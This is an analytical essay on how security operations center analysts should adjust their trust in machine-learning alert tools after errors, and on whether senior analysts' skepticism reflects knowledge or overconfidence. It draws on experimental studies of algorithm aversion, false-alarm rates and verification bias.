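An analyst who catches a model in an error should usually trust it less. How much less depends on the kind of mistake and on how many of the model's verdicts the analyst has already checked. Some experiments suggest that early errors reduce people's trust for longer than the model's later record justifies, but in one experiment that gave people the right answer every time, their trust recovered. Analysts in a security operations center often don't get the right answer, because nobody investigates the alerts they dismiss, so even a careful analyst can go on doubting a tool that performs better than they do.

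### What one error should change

A sharp loss of trust after an early error is not by itself a sign of algorithm aversion, because one error lowers an analyst's estimate of a tool's accuracy more when the analyst has checked few of its verdicts. If an analyst has checked five verdicts and found four right, one more error lowers the estimate from 80% to about 67% (four out of six). If the analyst has checked 100 and found 80 right, one more error lowers it from 80% to about 79% (80 out of 101).

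If an analyst's estimate of a tool's accuracy falls quickly after early errors, it should also recover quickly. A tool that gets two of its first six verdicts wrong and the next 14 right has a record of 18 out of 20, or 90%. If its accuracy is constant, those two errors should count as much as they would at the end of the 20 verdicts. If its accuracy drifts, recent verdicts should count more than early ones. Either way, an analyst who still holds an early error against a tool after a long run of correct verdicts is making a mistake.

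Analysts should also consider their colleagues' experience with the tool. If colleagues on the same network have found 80 of its 100 verdicts right, and the first verdict an analyst sees turns out to be wrong, the analyst should still estimate the tool's accuracy at about 79%.

A single accuracy figure can mislead, however, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar inputs. Suppose the tool with 80 right verdicts out of 100 then mistakes the nightly backup for data theft ten nights in a row. Its overall accuracy drops to 73%, but the analyst has learned mainly about its backup alerts, and about 80% of its other verdicts should still be right. Even the first error could justify doubting the next backup alert, if the analyst can see that the tool doesn't take the backup schedule into account.

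Closing a whole class of alerts unread takes much more evidence. In the earlier example of a busy team that could check only alerts with at least a 3% chance of being real, the team would need about 100 false alerts in a row to be 95% confident that a class falls below that level. The class also has to be narrow, such as transfers to the usual backup server, or a real theft could fall within it and go unread.

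A missed attack should change an analyst's behavior more than a false alert does. Suppose an analyst has checked 200 benign verdicts without finding a miss and then finds one. If the analyst initially considered every miss rate equally likely, the estimated rate rises from about 0.5% to about 1%. The tool's estimated accuracy has barely changed, but the expected number of missed attacks has doubled, which could make many more benign verdicts worth re-checking. By contrast, alerts remain well worth checking even if precision falls from 80% to 67%.

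### Early errors and recovery

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) is the study closest to SOC work, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret. Participants triaged simulated alerts with an AI tool that sometimes gave misleading recommendations. Some accepted more and more of the recommendations and made decisions faster. Others, who had encountered misleading recommendations early, kept checking by hand and often overrode the tool, even after it became more accurate.

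Overriding good recommendations because of old errors is the mistake described above. But Malamas and Koutras don't give the number of participants, the size of the effects or any statistical tests, and some of the participants were not professional analysts. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so there was no comparison group that didn't see the early errors. The participants who reacted to those errors may have been more skeptical from the start.

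People were also more likely to accept a recommendation in assertive language, while those who already distrusted the tool took cautious language as confirmation that they were right. In this study, the wording affected people even when the quality of the alerts stayed the same. Their response would have been reasonable if the tool had hedged more when it was more likely to be wrong.

Malamas and Koutras suggest that both over-reliance and lasting skepticism can be rational responses to uncertainty and a heavy workload. Workload is a better reason for over-reliance than for skepticism, because accepting a recommendation takes less time than checking it by hand.

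*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of early errors more precisely, though in a game of rock-paper-scissors. The 88 participants played 50 rounds against a human opponent, with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round, they made a choice, saw the advice, decided whether to switch, and then learned how both options would have turned out.

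The more often the algorithm's advice would have won in the first five rounds, the less often players rejected it later (a correlation of −0.29). Early errors correlated with more rejection, weakly after five rounds (0.14, not statistically significant) and more clearly after 20 (0.31). Players therefore responded to early successes as well as early errors, which is evidence against the idea that only errors affect reliance.

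Five rounds were far too few to judge this algorithm, because always following it would have raised a player's chance of winning a round only from 30.8% to 35.2%. Still, the correlations don't prove that players overreacted. Some opponents were probably more predictable than others, so good early advice may have been a real sign that the algorithm would do well later.

Players were more clearly biased in how they judged their own decisions. The table shows how often they rejected the advice in the next round.

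| Result of the round | After accepting advice | After rejecting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21% | 55% |
| Draw | 28% | 56% |
| Loss | 33% | 39% |

Players treated a draw like a win after rejecting advice, but after accepting it, they were more likely to reject the next advice if they had drawn than if they had won. The pattern held when Gill and colleagues compared each player's decisions only with that player's other decisions, and they conclude that people were stricter with the algorithm than with themselves. An analyst might similarly count every false alert against the tool but treat a dismissed alert as a success if it had no visible consequences.

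People can also come to rely on advice again after a bad start. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people forecast a river's water level ten times. Some received advice labelled as an algorithm's, and others received the same numbers labelled as a human expert's. Following the first piece of advice cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the other nine pieces were good.

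The algorithm did not lose significantly more influence than the expert after the error. Between the second and tenth forecasts, the weight people gave to the algorithm's advice rose by about 28 percentage points more than the weight they gave to the expert's. That estimate is imprecise, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. The difference was slightly larger and statistically significant after adjusting for people's initial expectations.

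These participants had good conditions for learning because they saw the true water level after every forecast, whether or not they had followed the advice, and the advice came with its average error over the previous 34 periods. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, people made a single choice that they could not change.

### Frequent false alerts

A tool that is usually wrong might lead analysts to overlook real alerts. Layman and Roden tested this in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 volunteers from a university's security courses, its IT security office and computing mailing lists, and analyzed the results of 51. Each person judged 50 "impossible traveler" alerts, in which one account had logged in from two distant cities, and decided which to escalate. One group's alerts included 25 false ones (50%),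 and the other's included 43 (86%). The participants had a guide to judging the alerts, but nobody told them how many were false or whether their answers were right.

| | 50% false alerts | 86% false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of escalations (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alerts (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Decisions that were right (mean) | 75% | 76% |

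Most of the fall in precision would have occurred even if the two groups were equally skilled. Judging by its medians, the first group escalated about 83% of real alerts and 21% of false ones. Someone with the same rates who saw 7 real alerts and 43 false ones would escalate about 6 real and 9 false, for a precision of 39%. The higher share of false alerts therefore accounts for about 41 of the 47 percentage points. Layman and Roden conclude that a tool with 50% false alerts would make analysts more accurate, but the two groups got almost the same share of decisions right.

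The extra time is a more convincing drawback. People in the second group took about 40% longer, perhaps because they had seen too few real alerts to learn what one looked like. Layman and Roden cite an experiment that supports this explanation. Dutt and colleagues trained people on alerts of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, then tested everyone on a set with 32%. Those who had trained with more threats caught more of the threats in the test and raised fewer false alarms.

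The experiment also doesn't rule out some loss of detection. Participants escalated a mean of 78% of real alerts in the first group and 69% in the second. With only seven real alerts per person in the second group, a difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Some loss would be reasonable. When false alerts are six times as common as real ones, an ambiguous alert is less likely to be real than when the two are equally common, so an analyst should require stronger evidence to escalate it. One participant in the second group reported doing the opposite, escalating many doubtful alerts so that no threat would go unnoticed. That also makes sense if missing a threat is much worse than investigating a false alert.

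People react more strongly when they know how often an alarm is right. *Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) studied the "cry-wolf effect", in which false alarms make people respond less to later ones. Alarms interrupted 138 students during a demanding task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. In this and later experiments, the share of alarms people responded to tended to be about the same as the share that were true, which psychologists call *probability matching*.

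Matching is a poor policy if people can't tell which alarms are true. Suppose a quarter of them are, and a miss does 10 units of harm while a needless response does 1. Over 100 alarms, responding to all of them does 75 units of harm, ignoring all of them does 250, and responding to a random quarter, as matching would, does about 206. If the two errors were equally bad, ignoring every alarm would be best, and matching would again do worse. Without further information, either responding to every alarm or ignoring every alarm is always at least as good as responding to a random share.

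Matching often seems to be an intuitive response that people would correct if they thought about it. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people matched even when there was no pattern they could exploit, and that many who matched rated the better strategy as superior once someone described it. This suggests that matching is often not the sensible search for patterns that some psychologists have taken it to be.

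A response rate that matches an alarm's reliability doesn't prove that people are making a mistake. If a quarter of alerts are real, an analyst who investigates exactly those alerts makes no errors. The students also had another task, and ignoring some alarms may have helped them do it better. According to Layman and Roden, people check more alarms when they know the system is unreliable, but tend to respond to all or none when they lack the information to check. Responding to all or none is reasonable if people choose the right one, which is usually all when missing a real alarm would do serious harm.

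### Less checking of a reliable tool

Conversely, analysts may stop checking a tool that is rarely wrong. Cain (2016), in *Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security*, had 101 psychology students look for attacks in a list of log events with the help of a simulated intrusion detector. The detector missed either 2.75% or 40% of the attacks. Students using the better detector clicked for more details an average of about 188 times, compared with 397 for those using the poorer one.

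Cain calls this complacency, which normally means checking too little. But the poorer detector missed almost 15 times as many attacks, so its users had much more to gain from checking. The students with the better detector scored slightly higher at recognizing attacks, though the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that people check a more reliable detector less, but not that they check it too little.

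It also found that students with the better detector reported lower trust in it, but this may be a scoring error. The questionnaire had 12 questions with answers from 1 to 7, so nobody could score below 12, yet Cain reports scores from 5 to 35. That range would fit if the total covered only the five questions about distrust. If so, the lower scores meant less distrust, and students trusted the better detector more, as one would expect.

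The students learned how reliable the detector was from the training slides, not from its errors. The slides were confusing, because in one example a detector described as 60% reliable was expected to find 387 attacks and miss 39, which is a detection rate of 91%.

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) accepts that people can sensibly copy an assistant they have always found to be right. But it also predicts that, because people learn to judge for themselves by checking, they may learn less from an assistant that gives them no reason to check than from one that sometimes errs. An analyst who rarely checks a good tool could be making the right decision about each alert while becoming less able to notice when the tool gets worse.

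### Learning only from the alerts one investigates

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan study a supervisor who learns whether a machine was right only if they act. This problem is called *verification bias*. For example, a doctor who doesn't order a biopsy may never find out whether the patient was ill.

In the mathematical model, the supervisor forms an impression of each case and sees the machine's verdict. The supervisor also keeps an estimate of the probability that the machine is the better judge. When the combined evidence is strong enough, the supervisor acts, learns the truth and updates the estimate. Otherwise the estimate stays the same.

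The following numbers, chosen for illustration, show how this can go wrong. Suppose 10% of events are attacks, and missing one is ten times as bad as a needless investigation. An analyst working alone would flag 75% of attacks and 20% of harmless events. The tool is either better or worse than that, and each outcome the analyst observes changes the odds that it is better:

| Outcome | Frequency if the tool is better | Frequency if it is worse | Effect on the odds that it is better |
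|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an attack | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 |
| Misses an attack | 10% | 40% | ÷ 4 |
| Flags a harmless event | 10% | 30% | ÷ 3 |
| Clears a harmless event | 90% | 70% | × 1.29 |

Suppose the tool really is better. The analyst's opinion of it then moves in a cycle:

1. While the analyst is fairly confident in the tool, they investigate only the events it flags. Out of 1,000 events, it flags 90 attacks and 90 harmless events. Each attack multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each false alert divides them by 3, so every pair cuts them in half.
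2. The tool also correctly clears 810 harmless events, which is the best evidence of its quality. Nobody investigates them, so they don't improve the analyst's opinion.
3. The analyst's confidence falls until they start dismissing the tool's alerts and investigate only events that look suspicious to them.
4. Those events include many harmless ones that the tool had cleared. The analyst now sees that it was right about most of them, so confidence rises again, and the cycle repeats.

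De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if attacks are rare enough, the analyst goes on doubting a better tool forever. In the example, this happens whenever fewer than about 23% of events are attacks. Above that level, the analyst eventually learns that the tool is better. Conversely, if attacks are common enough (more than about 58% of events in the example), a run of correct alerts can permanently convince the analyst that a worse tool is better.

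The supervisor in the model is careful but not perfectly rational, because they ignore the information in unverified verdicts. In the example, the better tool flags 18% of events and the worse one flags 33%, so an analyst who knew these rates could tell the tools apart by counting alerts. But real analysts seldom know what rates to expect, and a low alert rate could also mean that a tool is missing attacks.

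SOC analysts may be in a worse position than this supervisor, who regains some confidence in the machine by continuing to investigate suspicious cases. An analyst who works mainly on the tool's alerts may have no such cases. If the analyst stops reading the alerts when the tool's record is four out of six, the record will still be four out of six a year later, even if the tool has improved greatly. The analyst may eventually learn that a dismissed alert was a real attack, but perhaps only after the attack has done serious damage.

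However, an analyst can check an alert much more easily than a doctor can confirm a diagnosis by ordering a biopsy. Reading the logs for a few minutes is often enough to tell whether the alert was real, even if the analyst then closes it. Verification bias is therefore a much bigger problem for analysts who dismiss alerts unread than for those who doubt them but check.

### Giving up on a tool too early

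Someone who learns about a tool only by using it also has to decide how long to keep trying it. This is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which a person chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits*, had 40 people judge 240 times which way a cloud of dots was moving. After each judgment, they could ask an AI for advice, and they saw its answer only if they asked. The AI was right 81% of the time and the participants were right 69% of the time on their own, but they asked for its advice less and less often, and some stopped asking after a few trials.

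Kumar and colleagues reproduced this pattern with simulated people who had no prejudice against AI. Each simulated person kept count of right and wrong answers and calculated optimistic estimates of their own accuracy and the AI's. They then subtracted ten percentage points from the estimate for the AI, to account for the effort of asking, and chose whichever source scored higher. One simulated person got a wrong answer the first time they asked the AI and never asked it again.

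That reaction depends heavily on what the simulated people believed at the start. Their initial belief about their own accuracy was equivalent to having seen seven right answers and four wrong ones, but their initial belief about the AI carried only as much weight as a fifth of one answer. A single error therefore cut the AI's estimated accuracy from 50% to about 8%. If they had started with a record of the AI getting 80 out of 100 answers right, the same error would have cut the estimate from 80% to about 79%. The simulation may therefore explain why someone gives up on an unfamiliar tool, but not why an analyst would ignore a tool's good local record.

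People who stopped asking the AI for help in the simulation also lost little, because its advantage averaged only about two points after the ten-point deduction for asking. An analyst who ignores a tool that catches real attacks could lose far more.

Even a learner who makes the best possible decisions can end up with the wrong opinion. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) considers someone who repeatedly decides whether to take a risk that is worth taking because the bad outcome is rare. The paper proves that an optimal learner either keeps taking the risk forever and learns the true probability of the bad outcome, or eventually stops and overestimates it. Those who stop do so after bad luck, and then get no further evidence to correct their estimates. We should therefore expect many analysts who have given up on a good tool to overestimate its error rate, even if none of them reasoned badly.

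A team has less excuse than a single analyst for giving up on a tool early, because its members can share what they learn. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and each of ten analysts has checked five of its verdicts. Each analyst has about a one-in-four chance of having seen at least two errors, which would put the tool's accuracy at 60% or less. If the team combines all 50 verdicts, the chance of an estimate that low is about one in a thousand, provided the errors are independent.

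A shared record still leaves out the alerts everyone dismisses. In a statement from ESMT Berlin, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan recommends learning from machines constantly instead of selectively. For a SOC, this could mean investigating a random sample of dismissed alerts, including those from tools analysts no longer trust.

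## How experience changes analysts' reliance

Senior analysts might doubt machine-learning verdicts more than junior ones because they know more, or because they overrate their own judgment. No published study appears to have tested which explanation is correct for professional SOC analysts. In other fields, experienced people often follow an algorithm's advice less than novices do, but they aren't always better at telling good advice from bad.

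### Knowledge or overconfidence

If a senior analyst's skepticism comes from knowledge, they should override a tool more than a junior does, and a larger share of their overrides should be right. If it comes from overconfidence, they should override more but gain nothing from it. These invented figures show the difference for 100 verdicts, 80 of them right:

| Analyst | Right verdicts overridden | Wrong verdicts overridden | Share of overrides that are right | Final decisions that are right |
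|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 8 | 4 | 33% | 76 |
| Senior with more knowledge | 8 | 14 | 64% | 86 |
| Senior with only more confidence | 20 | 10 | 33% | 70 |

The overconfident senior catches more than twice as many of the tool's mistakes as the junior, and may remember these catches as proof of good judgment. But this analyst also rejects 12 more correct verdicts, which outweighs the six extra catches if both errors are equally harmful. The overconfident senior would do better than the junior only if accepting a wrong verdict did more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

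A SOC's own records rarely allow a fair comparison of junior and senior analysts. Juniors pass on the alerts they can't settle, so seniors see harder cases, on which the tool is probably wrong more often. A senior with the same judgment as a junior could then override the tool more often and be right to do so more often. A fair test would give both analysts the same verdicts from the tool, including some wrong ones, and establish the truth without relying on either analyst.

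### Four kinds of experience

"Experience" can mean years in the profession, practice at a particular task, knowledge of the local network or familiarity with machine learning, and these don't always go together. An analyst who joined last month after ten years at another company knows little about the local network, and a recent graduate may understand machine learning better than anyone else on the team.

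*Friend or Foe?* (Wang, Gao and Agarwal, 2019), a study of people who code medical charts with the help of AI, distinguishes narrow experience (how much of the specific task someone has done) from broad experience (seniority).

Each kind of experience could affect reliance differently. Practice at sorting emails may make an analyst better at recognizing a malicious one. Local knowledge gives the analyst evidence that the tool lacks. Familiarity with machine learning might help an analyst guess which alerts a model is likely to get wrong, and so trust the others more. Analysts with years of service may have gained all of these, or mainly confidence and rank.

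### Evidence from security work

General security knowledge makes people better at recognizing attacks. In *Effects of Cyber Security Knowledge on Attack Detection*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) had people with and without such knowledge look for attacks on a simple simulated network. Those with the knowledge recognized more malicious events and mistook fewer harmless events for malicious ones, so they were better at telling the two apart.

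The advantage was smaller when people had to judge whether a whole sequence of events amounted to an attack. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez conclude that accurate decisions also require knowledge of the particular network. This is plausible, but they compared people with and without general knowledge, so their study doesn't measure how much local knowledge helps. The participants also judged the events for themselves rather than deciding whether to override a tool's verdict.

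*Developing expertise for network intrusion detection*, a field study that drew on interviews, mailing lists and user-group meetings, also treats local knowledge as part of an analyst's expertise. Such knowledge doesn't always take long to acquire. A new analyst at the university SOC could probably learn within a few months that students often set up tunnels. *Human-Centric Approach to Cyber Threat Identification* reports that specialized education and experience help people identify complex threats, but it is hard to tell from this how much years of work add to education.

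The only result on seniority from a trial with an AI tool comes from Microsoft's phishing trial, where Bono found that analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 percentage points higher than more experienced analysts. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported emails. If so, practice at the task mattered more than years of service. But Bono doesn't report how much of this work each participant did. The junior analysts may also have called more emails malicious overall, which would raise their recall even if they were no better at telling malicious emails from harmless ones.

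The trial came close to testing the two predictions, because every analyst who saw the agent's verdicts faced one planted miss and one planted false alarm. But Bono does not report agreement with the agent by experience, and the groups are too small for that breakdown to show much. Only 11 of these analysts had less than a year's experience, and 19 had more than three. Because each analyst faced only one planted miss, the difference between the two groups' rates of agreement with the agent on it would have a margin of error of about 37 percentage points.

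Comparisons between small groups are especially unreliable because individual analysts differ so much. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts from the same SOC triaged the same unranked queue. One escalated 62% of the alerts, another 24% and the third 17%, and they agreed no more often than expected by chance. If the first analyst had happened to be the most senior, a comparison by seniority would have shown a large effect that might only reflect one person's habits.

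Studies of what analysts want from explanations compare experience levels, but they record preferences rather than reliance. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24, all with one to seven years' experience. Several interviewees with more than three years' experience wanted the tool to make them faster and had little use for basic descriptions of attacks or step-by-step guidance, though they thought newcomers would benefit from these.

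Rastogi and colleagues also suggest that junior analysts may blindly trust an authoritative explanation they don't fully understand, while senior threat hunters may ignore advice if its explanation seems too simple. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not measure how often either group accepted wrong verdicts or rejected right ones. Chowdhury and Tanvir outlined an experiment with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners that could help, but left it for future work.

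There is very little direct evidence on professional analysts. It includes one result on how seniority affects the share of attacks they find, but none on whether senior analysts are more often right when they override a detection.

### Evidence from other fields

The clearest test of the two predictions comes from education. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. After a short training module, both groups judged some cases alone and others with a verdict from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. The table averages the four versions of the task in which people saw the AI's verdict, and its last row is a new calculation from the paper's figures.

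| | Tutors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Right decisions with AI | 72% | 76% |
| Right AI verdicts rejected | 18% | 11% |
| Wrong AI verdicts rejected | 30% | 20% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 30% | 32% |

The tutors overrode the AI about 60% more often than the novices, but their overrides were no more likely to be right, as we would expect if they were overconfident. The novices followed the AI's mistakes more often, but they still did better overall because the AI was usually right.

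However, without AI, the tutors were no better at the task than the novices. The result shows that people with a relevant background can override AI more even when that background gives them no extra skill. It may not apply to analysts who are better than their junior colleagues. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39, which could explain some of the difference.

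The tutors' skepticism would have helped them do better than the novices if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, assuming each group's rates of rejecting right and wrong verdicts stayed the same. Skepticism that an analyst sensibly learned from a poor detector could therefore hurt their accuracy when the company buys a better one.

A military study looks more favorable to people with training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. The two groups rejected right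 advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials.

If the cadets were harder to mislead but no more likely to reject good advice, their skepticism seems to come from knowledge. They were better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

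The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to trust. The number of trials is roughly what we would expect if Kahn and colleagues had counted every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. If they did, a participant who agreed with the AI from the start and kept the right answer would count as having rejected its advice.

The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the public's rates barely differed between the two conditions (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues accounted for the other differences. It is unclear why the cadets were harder to mislead.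 They were students, not veterans, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public sample.

Experienced workers sometimes override an algorithm when it is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed a wrong estimate of risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This suggests that their overrides reflected some knowledge, but the study as cited doesn't show whether senior staff had more of it.

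In their own experiment, by contrast, Lee and colleagues showed college admissions officers a score for each of 19,545 applications, from one of two similarly accurate models chosen at random. The models often disagreed, but a more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers may have sensibly treated the score as a rough guide, or they may have largely ignored it. Unlike a security alert, which either belongs to an attack or doesn't, an admissions decision has no agreed right answer that could settle this.

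Even trained professionals can give an algorithm too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and treated them as independent of their own information.

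An analyst could also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of being malicious, a tool's alert has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the analyst's own reading of the log has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives a 29% chance of an attack. But if the analyst's reading rests only on the clue that triggered the alert, the chance is still about 9%. Double-counting makes people too confident when they agree with a tool, and underweighting its advice makes them too ready to overrule it when they disagree. Agarwal and colleagues' results are a good reason to value an analyst's local information, but they don't show that senior experts weigh an algorithm's advice better than junior ones.

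Experienced people's stated trust may also be a poor guide to their behavior. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an exploratory comparison of 240 people making investment decisions with an AI's advice. The 88 who described themselves as advanced or expert investors moved less toward the advice than the others, yet they expressed more "moral trust" in the AI. Moving less isn't necessarily wise, and people who call themselves experts may simply be more confident.

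In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, a study of corporate IT support workers, Allen and Choudhury argue that experience makes people better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes but also more averse to its accurate advice. They expect people with an intermediate amount of experience to work best with an algorithm, because people learn less from practice over time. If this is true in a SOC, a study that compared only newcomers with veterans might find no difference in performance, because newcomers would accept too many wrong verdicts and veterans would reject too many right ones.

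### Why years in a SOC need not bring accuracy

People learn to detect attacks much better when they find out whether they were right. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, in *Training for the Unknown*, call detailed and timely feedback a major factor in improving performance, because it helps people identify which features matter and form rules about them. SOC analysts often get little such feedback, especially on alerts they close.

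Suppose that over five years an analyst sees alerts from 300 real attacks, escalates 180 and closes 120. If only one in 20 of the closed attacks is ever discovered, the analyst learns of six misses. Their apparent detection rate is 180 out of 186, or 97%, but their true rate is 60%. An equally skilled colleague with six months' experience would get a similar impression from a tenth as many cases. The veteran therefore has much more apparent evidence of their accuracy without being any more accurate. Even if a tool had flagged all 120 closed attacks, the veteran would know of only six times they were wrong to override it.

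One analyst whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed was willing to use extra information that was only 60% accurate, expecting to learn from experience when it was wrong. Analysts can learn this only if they check the information.

Analysts get better feedback on some alerts than on others. An analyst who phones an employee about a strange login, or asks an administrator about a large transfer, often gets a clear answer within minutes. Over years, analysts can learn a lot from these answers about what harmless activity looks like on their network, but they learn much less about attacks whose alerts they closed without asking anyone.

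Long experience with a tool can also become outdated. A newcomer who has seen only the last two months of alerts may judge a retrained model more accurately than someone who spent three years with a noisy earlier version.

Seniority alone is therefore weak evidence in a dispute over a verdict. A team can learn more from how an analyst's earlier overrides turned out, if someone checked them, or from the analyst's reason for the current override. If a senior analyst says that the nightly backup caused an alert, a junior analyst can check the backup schedule. The explanation would be just as good if it had come from the junior analyst.
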